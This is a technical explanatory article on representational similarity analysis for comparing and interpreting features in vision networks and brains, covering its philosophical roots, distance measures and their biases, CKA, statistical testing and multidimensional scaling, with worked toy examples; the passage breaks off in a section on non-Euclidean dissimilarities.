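# Representational similarity analysis for interpreting features in vision neural networks

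## What is representational similarity analysis, and what is it meant to show?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for describing what a population of neurons, or a layer of an artificial neural network, encodes. An experimenter shows the system a set of images, records how the whole population responds to each one, and measures how much the responses differ for every pair of images. The experimenter can inspect the resulting table of differences directly or compare it with one derived from a second network, a brain region, people's judgements of similarity, or a hypothesis about which properties of the images matter. Neuroscientists gave the method its name and present form in 2008. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) counts more than 3,300 citations of the founding article.

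### Two systems with no units in common

The method addresses the difficulty of matching units between two systems, where a unit is anything whose response to an image is a single number, such as a neuron, a recording channel, or a node in an artificial network. Suppose two image classifiers sort the same photographs equally well, but one has 50 units in its middle layer and the other has 80. There is no reason to match unit 12 in the first with unit 12 in the second. This would be true even if both had 50 units, because the numbering is arbitrary and training may have divided the task differently among each network's units. Matching a network to a brain is harder still. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way of recording from human visual cortex, measures blood oxygen in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, and no node in a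 network naturally corresponds to a voxel.

One solution is to fit a mapping, such as by predicting each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally need separate data. RSA does not require them. The 2025 tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* offers an analogy. Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo differ hugely in land area, but that alone does not mean they differ in layout. To compare their layouts, one could measure the distances between the same landmarks within each city, such as the station, town hall and airport, and then compare the two lists.

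A toy network with two units illustrates the same thing with numbers. In response to images of a cat, a dog and a truck, the first unit gives 9, 8 and 1, and the second gives 2, 3 and 7. The list of all units' responses to one image is its response pattern, so the cat's pattern is (9, 2), the dog's is (8, 3) and the truck's is (1, 7). Plotted as points on a graph, the cat and dog are close together and the truck is far from both. The straight-line distance, one of several measures of difference in use, is 1.4 between cat and dog, 8.1 between dog and truck, and 9.4 between cat and truck. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a grid of these distances, with the three images along both rows and columns and zeros on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself. The arrangement of points that the distances describe is the representational geometry. A real population has hundreds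 or thousands of units, so the graph has that many axes, but the procedure is the same.

A second example network has three units, and its patterns for cat, dog and truck are (0, 5, 1), (1, 5, 2) and (6, 0, 3). Its points lie in a space with one more dimension, and none of its units behaves quite like a unit of the first network. Its RDM is still three by three, and the distances for the same pairs are 1.4, 7.1 and 8.1, which rank in the same order as the first network's. An RSA score measures this agreement as a single number, usually the correlation between the entries of the two RDMs.

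We can't tell from the three distances which features produced them. A feature here is a property of images that a system encodes or uses, such as curvature, colour or animacy (whether the thing pictured is alive). Both toy networks separate the animals from the truck, but they might do so by animacy, fur or the absence of wheels.

### Relations in place of resemblance

The idea behind the table is older than the method. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the relations among internal states should mirror the relations among the objects they represent, which they called a second-order isomorphism. The internal state for a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. This differs from an account going back to Aristotle, in which an internal state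 represents an object by resembling it, so that something about the state for a tomato is red and round. Nobody now expects brain activity to have the shape of the object it represents.

Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea in the 1990s. In his account, the visual system compares the shape in view with a modest number of reference shapes instead of reconstructing its geometry. Each reference shape has a module tuned to it, and the module's response falls as the shape in view becomes less similar to that reference. (A unit's tuning is the way its response varies with the image, or with some property of it.) A giraffe might be fairly similar to a horse, slightly similar to a dog and barely similar to a car. Those similarities are enough to place it among other shapes, including shapes for which the system has no module.

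Edelman also distinguished three levels of faithfulness for such a mapping. The weakest only requires different shapes to produce different responses, which lets a system recognise things it has met before but gives it no basis for treating a new thing like a familiar one. A better mapping also preserves each shape's nearest neighbour, and the best preserves the rank order of all the distances. With enough shapes, the original arrangement can be recovered from that order alone, apart from its position, orientation and scale. Noda, Aschauer and colleagues (2024), in *Representational maps in the brain*, draw a similar contrast for neural recordings. If every stimulus evoked a pattern equally distinct from all the others, they write, the brain would have something like a randomised list, good for identifying items but poor for inferring anything about a new one. In an RDM, that code would give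 every off-diagonal cell the same value.

Objects resemble each other in many ways. A fire engine, for example, resembles a truck in function and a tomato in colour. So the claim that a network's internal relations mirror external ones means little until someone specifies which external relations. In practice, users of RSA build a separate table for each candidate set of relations and see which fits the network's internal relations.

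### Can two minds have the same geometry and different thoughts?

Philosophers faced the problem of mismatched units before neuroscientists did. Impressed by early neural networks, Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents the world through patterns of activity across its neurons, and that each pattern is a position in a space of possible states. To find out whether two people represent dogs alike, one would compare the positions of their patterns for dogs. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that no two brains share a space because they differ in number of neurons, wiring and experience. They said Churchland's theory "offers no robust account of content identity".

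Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell gave a technical reply, published in full in 2000. As Kieval (2022) describes in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, they trained small three-layer networks to classify colours, varying how the input layer encoded each colour and the number of hidden units (those between input and output). For each network, they computed the distance between the hidden-layer patterns for every pair of colours. With n colours, this gives n(n − 1)/2 distances regardless of the number of hidden units, so they could correlate one network's list of distances with another's. The correlations were high despite the differences in architecture. Kieval finds the procedure nearly identical to RSA and notes that the 2008 paper cites it as an inspiration.

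Churchland took this as a decisive answer. He would give up identity of content, settle for similarity, and measure it by how each system arranges its own states. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a critique of the method, recounts Fodor and Lepore's reply in its supplement. They had never doubted that someone could find a formula for comparing spaces of different dimension, but they questioned whether the formula measures sameness of meaning. If one person's space has a dimension for loyalty and another's does not, the similarity of their concepts of a dog depends on how much loyalty counts towards being a dog, which the geometry does not determine. Identical geometries can also carry different contents. One person might place dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness,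 so the coordinates would match even though the thoughts differ.

Kieval reports a further objection, about holism. If a state gets its content from its position relative to every other state, one can compare only entire spaces across two systems, not individual states.

The critique holds that most of this carries over to RSA, and that systems with the same geometry can encode very different properties of the images. The dog example alone is weak support for this, because two systems can easily match on one item. RSA compares distances over a whole set, so for the confusion to arise, the distances between animals in size and speed would have to follow much the same pattern as their distances in usefulness and furriness. That would be a considerable coincidence with a large and varied set of images. But experimenters choose their images, often only a few dozen, and the properties of natural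 objects tend to be correlated. Whether the confusion arises is therefore an empirical question about the particular image set. The distinction Fodor and Lepore insisted on still applies, because a high correlation between two RDMs is evidence that two systems arrange the images alike, but it takes a further argument to conclude that they do so on the basis of the same properties.

### The 2008 framework

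In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini aimed, unlike the philosophers, to connect three branches of neuroscience that had trouble exchanging results: brain-activity measurement, behavioural measurement, and computational modelling. Each produces data in its own format, but an RDM gives them a common one, provided that everyone uses the same stimuli. To demonstrate this, they took fMRI responses from early visual cortex and the fusiform face area (a region that responds strongly to faces) as subjects viewed pictures of objects, and related both regions to computational models ranging from simple to complex.

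Kriegeskorte and Kievit divide an analysis into three steps: estimating a response pattern for each stimulus in a chosen brain region or network layer, computing the RDM, and comparing it with other RDMs. The experimenter can also build an RDM from people's similarity judgements, their confusions between stimuli, or their reaction times when telling stimuli apart. To judge whether an agreement between two RDMs could be chance, the experimenter shuffles the stimulus labels of one many times and checks how often the shuffled version correlates with the other as well as the original does. Laakso and Cottrell already had the core of this procedure. The newer framework extended it to brain data and behaviour, and added statistical tests for deciding between models.

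People now use the method in three rather different ways. One is to describe a single system. The experimenter looks at the RDM, or at a map made from it by multidimensional scaling, to see which images the population groups together and which it keeps apart. This gives more detail than the more common test of training a classifier on the responses to distinguish two categories. Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketch ten hypothetical geometries for a set of dark and light items, and the two classes are discriminable in eight of them. In one of these eight, the categories form tight, separate clusters. In another, they lie on either side of a line through a single cloud, and in a third, the dark items have collapsed into a point amid a ring of light ones. A later processing stage could do quite different things with each. Kriegeskorte and Kievit caution that looking at RDMs is exploratory, and that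 theoretical conclusions need statistical tests and hypotheses stated beforehand.

RSA can also test a hypothesis about a feature. The experimenter constructs a model RDM, which is the RDM expected if the population encoded only that feature, and correlates it with the measured one. For animacy, the model RDM would have small values for two animals or two artefacts and large values for one of each. A correlation with a single model is weak evidence, since the animacy model might fit the data only because animals tend to be rounder than tools. Good studies therefore compare competing models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit review a study that tested whether a region in the temporal lobe encodes the direction in which a pictured face is looking. It compared a model of that direction with one built from low-level image properties and another that recorded only where the gaze fell relative to the observer.

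The third use compares two systems without any hypothesis about features, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their colour networks. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, presents the method as a way to compare species, test models, and follow how a representation changes from one stage of processing to the next. Not having to match units is most useful here, but the result also has least to do with any particular feature. A network's and a monkey's representations may match closely in which images are alike while the experimenter has no idea what makes those images alike.

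### What would count as explaining the features?

Someone who claims that RSA has explained the features a vision network learned might mean one of three things, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

They might mean that we know which properties of images a layer distinguishes. This is closest to what the RDM is meant to show. In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) state that if the noise in the responses has the same spread in every direction and for every stimulus, and its distribution is known, then the geometry determines all the information that the response patterns carry about the stimuli, including how well one could decode any property from them. This applies only to the stimuli in the experiment, and if two properties coincide across those stimuli, both are equally decodable. For example, the cat and the dog are alive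 and have fur, while the truck is not alive and has no fur, so the two properties are equally decodable from the responses to these three stimuli.

A more demanding reading is that we know which units, or which directions in the space (weighted combinations of units), carry a property. Someone looking for a network's curve detectors needs to know this. An RDM alone cannot provide this information, because rotating the whole cloud of points leaves every distance unchanged. Rotating the first toy network's points by 45 degrees about the origin moves the cat's pattern from (9, 2) to about (4.9, 7.8). This changes the tuning of both units, but the RDM stays the same. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen compare the aspects of a neural code to the layers of an onion, with the tuning of individual units as a layer one peels off to reach the geometry.

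Whether that is a loss depends on what one wants to explain. On a standard philosophical view, a model explains a mechanism only if its parts map onto the mechanism's parts, and RSA provides no such mapping. Kieval still defends the method. He argues that its simplifications bring out causal patterns that a network and a brain share, so it can indirectly help explain the brain's mechanism. This defence is reasonable when the network serves as a model of a brain, because researchers cannot record most of the brain's neurons. It seems to help less when the goal is to explain the network itself, because researchers can inspect every unit.

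Finally, they might mean that we know which properties the network uses to produce its output. A readout is a later stage, often just a weighted sum, that computes an output from a response pattern. A layer may respond quite differently to photographs taken on grass and on sand while the readout gives that difference no weight. For Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, calling activity a representation implies that neurons further along use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. They add that researchers who find they can decode a property often tacitly assume it is used in this way. They recommend testing this by manipulating the activity and looking for an effect on behaviour. That is difficult in a brain, but in an artificial network an experimenter can silence a unit or remove a direction and see within seconds whether the classification changes. Computing an RDM from the layer's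 responses involves no such intervention, and the RDM would be the same whether or not the readout used the difference between grass and sand.

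## How is a similarity matrix computed from unit responses?

Response patterns are easy to obtain from most artificial networks, because the network gives the same numbers every time it processes the same image, but obtaining them from a brain takes much more work. An fMRI scanner records a time series for each voxel, and the experimenter fits a linear model to estimate how strongly each image drove that voxel. With electrode recordings, the experimenter usually averages the activity over a time window. Both methods produce a table with one row per image and one column per unit.

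### Four images and three units

Suppose three units respond to a dog with (4, 1, 0), to a cat with (3, 1, 0), to a car with (0, 1, 4) and to a truck with (0, 2, 4). The squared Euclidean distance between two response patterns is the sum of the squared differences in each unit. The dog and cat patterns differ by 1 in the first unit only, so their squared distance is 1. The dog and car patterns differ by 4 in both the first and third units, so their squared distance is 16 + 16 = 32.

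A second system has two units, whose responses to the same images are (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 2). Four images make six pairs, so each system has six distances.

| Pair | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1 | 1 |
| dog, car | 32 | 13 |
| dog, truck | 33 | 8 |
| cat, car | 25 | 8 |
| cat, truck | 26 | 5 |
| car, truck | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is about 0.88. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank, is about 0.81. In both systems, the animals are close together and the vehicles are close together. However, the truck is slightly further from each animal than the car is in the first system, and nearer in the second. The Spearman correlation also counts the tiny gap between 32 and 33 in the first system as a full rank.

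### What each distance leaves out

Euclidean distance depends on the raw size of the differences, so a unit whose responses range from 0 to 100 will affect the distance far more than one whose responses range from 0 to 1, even if the second unit is more reliable. Shifting or rotating all the response vectors together doesn't change the distances between them.

Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, computed across units. It ranges from 0 to 2 and ignores each pattern's average level and overall strength. For example, the patterns (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) have a correlation distance of 0 because the second is double the first, but their squared Euclidean distance is 17. Ignoring this difference may be useful if the second pattern comes from the same photograph at higher contrast, but it discards relevant information if a later stage of the network uses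 response strength.

Weak patterns cause a different problem. When the units barely respond to two images, the measurements are mostly noise, and two patterns of independent noise have a correlation near 0. Although the responses can't be used to tell these images apart, their correlation distance is near 1, compared with about 0.004 for the dog and the cat.

Mahalanobis distance measures differences relative to the noise. The experimenter estimates how the units' responses vary when the image stays the same, transforms the space so that this variation has the same spread in every direction, and then takes the Euclidean distance. If Δ is the difference between two patterns, written as a row, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the squared distance is ΔΣ⁻¹Δᵀ. Suppose the first of the three units has a noise variance of 4, the others have a variance of 1, and their noise is independent.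 The squared distance between dog and cat then falls from 1 to 0.25, while that between car and truck stays at 1, because car and truck differ in a less noisy unit. The measure discards the absolute size of the responses. It suits brain data, where researchers often want to know how well two images could be told apart from the recorded activity. A deterministic network has no trial-to-trial noise, so an experimenter who wants a Mahalanobis distance for one has to decide what noise to assume.

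### Why noise pushes patterns apart

If two images evoke the same true pattern, their true distance is zero, but noise will still make the measured patterns differ a little. Squaring makes every error positive, so the estimated distance is too large on average. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derive the size of this bias in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. They divide squared distances by the number of units and average the measurements over M independent runs. The expected estimate is then the true squared distance plus the noise variance of the pattern difference divided by M, so more runs reduce the bias but never remove it.

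Cross-validation removes the upward bias that noise adds to squared distances, because it never multiplies an error by itself. Suppose the true difference between two patterns is zero, but noise makes the first run give a difference of (1, −1, 0) and the second (−1, 0, 1). Averaging the runs gives (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.5. The cross-validated estimate instead multiplies the two runs' differences unit by unit and adds the products, which gives −1. Another pair of runs might give +1. Errors in separate runs are independent, so their products average to zero, while any true difference remains because it appears in both runs.

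When the true value is zero, unbiased estimates must average zero, so some of them will be negative. Rounding the negative estimates up to zero would bring the bias back. Because distances cannot be negative, these estimates are not strictly distances, which is one reason for using the broader term "dissimilarity".

Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis, applies the same method after adjusting for noise. Its formula is Δ₁Σ⁻¹Δ₂ᵀ, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences from separate runs. It leaves out differences that do not recur across runs, which are mostly noise but can include real changes, such as a subject growing used to a picture. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) introduced a related measure, which finds the weighted sum of units that best separates two images in one half of the data, applies it to the other half,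 and expresses the separation as a t value. When the true distance is zero, this value is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Unbiased estimates vary more because they discard the products of each run with itself. According to Diedrichsen and colleagues' formulas, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1) with M runs. It doubles with two runs but rises by only a seventh with eight.

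Whether cross-validated distances are worth using depends on how evenly noise affects the ordinary ones. If noise inflates every squared distance by the same amount, a Pearson or rank correlation between RDMs is unaffected. But an image with fewer usable trials will seem too far from all the others, and images that always follow one another in the scanner share some of their noise and will seem too close. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated the second case with four conditions, no signal, and a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. They compared two models, one grouping the first condition with the second and the third with the fourth, the other grouping the first with the third and the second with the fourth. With ordinary distances and Pearson correlation, the first model won 76.8 per cent of the time. With cross-validated distances and a comparison that keeps the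 zero point, each model won half the time, as expected without signal. When the noise was independent across conditions, ordinary distances picked the right model slightly more often than cross-validated ones.

### Two ways to subtract a mean

Experimenters often subtract means before they compute an RDM, and two different operations have similar names. One subtracts each pattern's average across units from that pattern, which correlation distance already does. The other subtracts each unit's average response over all the images from that unit's responses. This second step is common in fMRI, and Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) call it "subtracting the mean pattern" in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*.

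Subtracting the mean pattern shifts all the points so that their centre is at the origin. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, but it can greatly change correlation distances, because they depend on each pattern's direction from the origin. For example, if (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) are the only two patterns, their mean is (6, 1.5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (−2, −0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0). The correlation distance rises from 0, the smallest possible value, to 2, the largest.

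With more images, the result can be mistaken for a discovery. In *What do across-subject analyses really tell us about neural coding?*, Ramírez, Revsine and Merriam (2020) fed five artificial images to 20 randomly connected two-layer networks, which stood for 20 subjects. The images stood for five views of a head, from one profile to the other. In some simulations, they made certain images slightly stronger than others. These imbalances accounted for the similarities they observed between patterns, and they report that "deceptively complex representational structures emerge from arbitrary analysis choices", including mean subtraction.

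One of their settings multiplied the five images by 1.125, 0.9375, 0.875, 0.9375 and 1.125. In a simpler case than theirs, all five views would evoke the same pattern and only its strength would vary, so every correlation distance would be 0. Because the factors average 1, subtracting the mean pattern would leave the same pattern multiplied by 0.125, −0.0625, −0.125, −0.0625 and 0.125. The two profiles would then correlate perfectly with each other and perfectly negatively with the three views between them. A researcher could easily conclude that the population treats left and right profiles as equivalent, even though the profiles only evoked a slightly stronger response than the other views.

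Ramírez and colleagues argue that biases in the choice of images can explain one published report of such mirror-symmetric coding in human face areas. They separately criticise that study for comparing each person's patterns with the average of other people's after aligning their brains anatomically. But the arithmetic of the subtraction is the same in a single brain or network. An experimenter can guard against its effects by checking whether the result holds without the subtraction, or by using a Euclidean measure.

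### Which comparison between two RDMs?

Pearson correlation between RDMs suits a hypothesis that predicts the distances up to an overall scale and an additive constant. Rank correlation requires only that the hypothesis predict their order. Nili and colleagues generally recommend rank correlation for fMRI because blood oxygen may not rise in proportion to neural activity. The measured distances could then be nonlinearly related to a model's predictions even if the model gets the neural distances right.

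Ties in a model RDM make ranks harder to compare. A model RDM for animacy, for example, has only two values, so it doesn't predict the order of distances that share a value. Kendall's tau-a compares every pair of cells. A pair scores 1 if both RDMs order its cells the same way, −1 if they order them oppositely, and 0 if either RDM has a tie. Tau-a is the total score divided by the number of pairs. For the two toy systems it is 0.60. Spearman's correlation penalizes ties less. In a simulation where Nili and colleagues knew the true geometry, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category models significantly above the true model, while tau-a ranked the true model first. Tau-a is slow to compute for large RDMs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) offers a faster substitute called rho-a.

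Cosine similarity is like Pearson correlation but does not first subtract the average distance. A distance of zero therefore keeps its meaning, which some hypotheses depend on. Suppose two models have the same two categories, but between-category distances are twice the within-category distances in one and four times in the other. Subtracting the mean and rescaling makes the two lists of distances identical, so Pearson correlation cannot distinguish the models, whereas cosine similarity can if the distances are unbiased. The drawback is that cosine values tend to be high. The two toy systems have a cosine of 0.96, but a model that makes all six distances equal, and so contains no information about which images are more alike, scores 0.82 against the first system. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest reporting that uninformative model as a baseline.

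All these measures treat every cell of the table equally, as if each had been measured separately, even though the dog's pattern enters three of the six distances. If noise pushes that pattern away from the others, all three distances rise together. Suppose all true distances are zero and the noise is equal and independent across images. The dog's noise then makes up half the variance of both the dog-cat difference and the dog-car difference, so these differences have a correlation of 0.5, and their squares have a correlation of 0.5², or 0.25. Distances with no image in common, such as dog to cat and car to truck, are uncorrelated.

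The 4,186 distances from an experiment with 92 images are not independent observations. Noise is largest in the direction in which all distances rise and fall together. With 40 images, the noise variance in this direction is 40 times that in most other directions. A whitened comparison corrects for this by giving less weight to the noisier directions. If d and m are the two lists of distances, written as column vectors, and V is the covariance matrix of the errors, the whitened cosine is dᵀV⁻¹m divided by the square root of (dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m).

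Ignoring the dependence does not usually lead researchers to choose the wrong model, but it wastes data. Diedrichsen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which it led to 3 to 12 per cent fewer correct choices than the best available test. They also simulated data from the designs of three published fMRI experiments, one of which compared responses to 92 object images with eight layers of a neural network. Whitening brought the number of correct choices close to the theoretical maximum in many cases and helped most when there were many images.

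### Centered kernel alignment

People who study artificial networks often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from similarities. It subtracts each unit's average response over the images, then takes the dot product of every pair of patterns by multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products. The resulting table is a representational similarity matrix (RSM). In the first toy system, the centred dog pattern has a dot product of 9.125 with itself, the cat's has 5.625 with itself, and the two have 6.875 with each other. The squared distance between them is therefore 9.125 + 5.625 − 2 × 6.875 = 1. An RSM of this kind contains the same information as an RDM of squared Euclidean distances.

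To compare two systems, linear CKA multiplies their RSMs cell by cell and sums the products. It then divides this sum by the square root of the product of two other sums, each found by multiplying one RSM by itself cell by cell and adding up the results. For the toy systems, linear CKA is 234.5 / √(825.25 × 73), or about 0.96.

The whitened cosine of the two columns of distances in the table above exactly equals the CKA score. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that this always holds for ordinary squared distances if the whitening assumes equal and independent noise across images. Distances are correlated because each is built from RSM cells that it shares with others, and whitening removes these correlations. A CKA score and a conventional RSA score for the same two layers can therefore differ considerably, as 0.96 and 0.81 do here, even when they reflect the same geometry. CKA centres each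 unit, which subtracts the mean pattern, but this is harmless here because CKA never rescales individual patterns to a common length.

Like any measure built on uncorrected distances, CKA is unreliable when data are scarce, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose two systems produce random numbers unrelated to the images or to each other. If each system has far more units than there are images, all of its patterns are nearly the same distance apart, so the two RSMs look almost alike. For independent Gaussian responses with P units in each system and K images, CKA is roughly P/(P + K). With 100 images, that is about 0.91 for 1,000 units and about 0.99 for 10,000 units. A Pearson correlation between the two RDMs would be close to zero, because it subtracts the average distance.

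*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that comparisons between networks and brains typically have many more units than images, and that researchers have continued to publish results using uncorrected CKA since a corrected version became available. The paper recommends the corrected version and control comparisons with random data and shuffled data. Its experiments suggest that part of an uncorrected score reflects general structure in neural recordings, which could make an unrelated network look somewhat brain-like.

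The opposite error arises when an experimenter records only a few units from a large population. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that existing estimators then give scores that are too low, even after a correction for the limited number of images. The cause resembles the way noise inflates distances. The denominator of the formula compares a sample of units with itself, which squares the sampling error, while the numerator multiplies errors from two separate samples. The paper derives a correction for both kinds of sampling and tests it on synthetic data and on recordings from visual areas V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex. Conventional estimates were furthest below the correct value for high-dimensional representations and those with complex semantic content.

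Comparing scores between areas or layers is therefore risky when the numbers of units differ. A brain area might appear less similar to a network than a neighbouring area does because the electrodes recorded fewer of its cells. In an artificial network, the experimenter can record every unit, so only the images need to be sampled.

### Testing a named feature

A model RDM for animacy gives the six pairs of toy images, in the order of the table, distances of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its Pearson correlation is 0.98 with the first system and 0.83 with the second. A rival hypothesis is that the systems encode size. Ranking the cat 1, the dog 2, the car 3 and the truck 4 and taking the differences between ranks gives distances of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1, which correlate at 0.52 with the first system and 0.11 with the second. Animacy fits both systems better than size does, but a model based on whether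 the object has wheels would fit exactly as well as animacy because it would have the same six distances.

Four images are far too few for the label-shuffling test. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and eight of them leave the animacy model unchanged, such as the one that swaps the dog with the cat, so the p value can never fall below one in three. Six images allow only 720 orders, and Nili and colleagues' toolbox requires at least 20 images for this test.

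With enough images, even a model that correlates weakly with the data can reach statistical significance. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data for 12 subjects and 92 images, then tested a range of candidate models, including simple image features and computational models of vision. All but one were significantly related to the simulated data, several with very small correlations. Nili and colleagues call a significant relationship "a very low bar". Label shuffling cannot show which of two models fits better, because it simulates the case where neither model is related to the data. To find out how reliably one model beats the other, the experimenter can compute the difference between their scores in each subject and test whether these differences are consistently above zero.

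A hypothesis may also involve several features whose relative weights are unknown. If curvature and colour drive separate sets of units, the squared distances are the sum of a curvature part and a colour part, so the experimenter can build one model RDM for each feature and fit the weights. The fit to the data used to set the weights will overstate how well the model predicts new data, so the experimenter has to set the weights on some images and subjects and test the prediction on others.

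### How well could a correct model do?

The noise ceiling estimates the score that the true model would reach, given the noise in the data and the differences between subjects. It helps researchers tell whether an animacy model that correlates at 0.3 with a brain region is a poor model or an excellent one tested on noisy data.

Because the true model is unknown, Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on its score. For the upper bound, they standardise each subject's RDM, average them, and correlate the average with every subject's RDM. No other RDM can have a higher average Pearson correlation with these subjects, so no model can score above this bound. It overestimates the true model's score because the average includes each subject's noise. For the lower bound, they leave out one subject at a time and correlate that person's RDM with the average of the rest. This underestimates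 the score because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy.

If the best model falls short of the lower bound of the noise ceiling, the data contain reliable structure that no candidate has captured. If it reaches the ceiling and the ceiling is far below 1, the experiment is too noisy to reveal any remaining faults in the model, and better data are needed. Reaching the ceiling shows that a model predicts the distances among these images as well as the data allow, but another feature that predicts the same distances would reach it too.

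### Would it hold for other images?

Most claims about features are meant to apply beyond the few dozen pictures in the experiment. But the most common test, which compares two models' scores across subjects, only supports claims about new people looking at the same pictures. Schütt and colleagues used simulations to measure the false positives that can result when researchers generalize from this test to new pictures. They simulated two models that performed equally well over a pool of 1,000 conditions, then drew a smaller set of conditions for each experiment. On any such set, one model will do slightly better by chance. Adding subjects measures that chance difference more precisely, so false positives became more frequent as the number of subjects grew. With 40 subjects, tests that accounted only for variation across subjects gave false positives in as many as 60 per cent of experiments,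 compared with an intended rate of 5 per cent.

To solve this, the analyst also treats the images as a sample. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws a new set of images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. Doing this many times shows how much the scores vary. If an image is drawn twice, the analyst drops the cell that compares it with itself, since that distance is zero by definition.

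Resampling subjects and images together, to allow for variation in both, exaggerates the uncertainty in a model's score. Suppose that differences between subjects contribute a variance of 1, the choice of images contributes 2, and measurement noise contributes 1, for a true total of 4. Resampling subjects alone gives 1 + 1 = 2, and resampling images alone gives 2 + 1 = 3, because each result includes the noise. Resampling both counts the noise three times and gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Schütt and colleagues' correction doubles the sum of the two separate variances and subtracts the joint one, which gives 2 × (2 + 3) − 6 = 4. The uncorrected method rarely produces false positives, but it will miss real differences between models.

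They tested the procedure on simulated fMRI data generated from a known layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Each data set used randomly chosen photographs, and its simulated voxels pooled nearby units and differed between subjects. They then used the analysis to identify the layer that had produced the data. The corrected uncertainty estimate was closer than the uncorrected one to the real variation between repeated experiments, and a wrong layer very rarely came out significantly better than the right one.

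The same caution applies to studies of artificial networks alone. An experimenter can compute a layer's RDM for 50 photographs without measurement error, so an animacy model's score on those photographs is exact. However, the score is only an estimate of how the model would do on other photographs, and running the network again on the same 50 does not improve that estimate.

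## How does multidimensional scaling turn the matrix into a map, and what can the map distort?

Few people can see a pattern in an RDM with thousands of dissimilarities. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the images as points on a map, usually a flat one, so that the distances between points approximate those dissimilarities. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, Groenen and Borg (2013) describe a 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code judged whether pairs of signals were the same or different. An MDS map of their confusions arranges the 36 signals by length in one direction and by the balance of short and long beeps in another, two patterns that are very hard to spot in the table of confusions.

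Some of what appears on a map of a network's responses comes from the mapping method or the choice of images rather than from the features the network encodes.

### Recovering coordinates from distances

The oldest workable version, now called classical MDS, comes from Torgerson (1952), in *Multidimensional Scaling*. For n images it has four steps.

1. Square every distance to get the table D².
2. Double-centre it by computing B = −½ J D² J, where J is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry.
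3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of B.
4. Multiply each eigenvector, scaled to length 1, by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each result gives every image's coordinate on one axis, and a flat map uses the two axes with the largest eigenvalues.

Double-centring takes each entry, subtracts its row mean and column mean, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. In the first toy system of four images and three units, the squared distance between dog and cat is 1, the dog's row averages 16.5, the cat's column averages 13, and the whole table averages 14.75. The new entry is −½ × (1 − 16.5 − 13 + 14.75) = 6.875. This is the dot product of the two patterns after subtracting each unit's mean response, so step 2 turns the RDM into the centred RSM that linear CKA uses.

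The eigenvalues of this table are about 28.7, 0.5, 0.28 and 0. Each one is the sum of the squared coordinates on its axis, so it measures how far the images spread out in that direction. The first two axes give this map:

| Image | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 3.00 | 0.07 |
| cat | 2.34 | −0.07 |
| car | −2.62 | −0.49 |
| truck | −2.72 | 0.49 |

The first axis separates animals from vehicles, and the second mostly separates the car from the truck. Together they keep 99 per cent of the total spread, most of which comes from the large gap between animals and vehicles. A map can preserve that gap and still shrink a small difference. The dog and the cat are 1 apart in the original space but only 0.68 apart on the map, while the car and the truck keep almost their full distance of 1.

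When the distances are Euclidean, classical MDS gives the same coordinates as principal component analysis (PCA), apart from possible mirror reflections. PCA finds the perpendicular directions in the space of units along which the responses vary most. If X is the table of centred responses, with a row for each image, PCA takes the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which compares units with units, and classical MDS takes those of XXᵀ, which compares images with images. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Classical MDS therefore has no advantage over PCA if an experimenter has a network's responses and wants Euclidean distances. PCA also gives each unit's weight on each axis, information that the RDM discards. MDS is more useful when there are no response patterns to analyse, as with people's judgements of similarity.

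### Dissimilarities that no map can match

B has negative eigenvalues when no set of points, in any number of dimensions, has the distances in the table. These eigenvalues can't be sums of squared coordinates, which are never negative.

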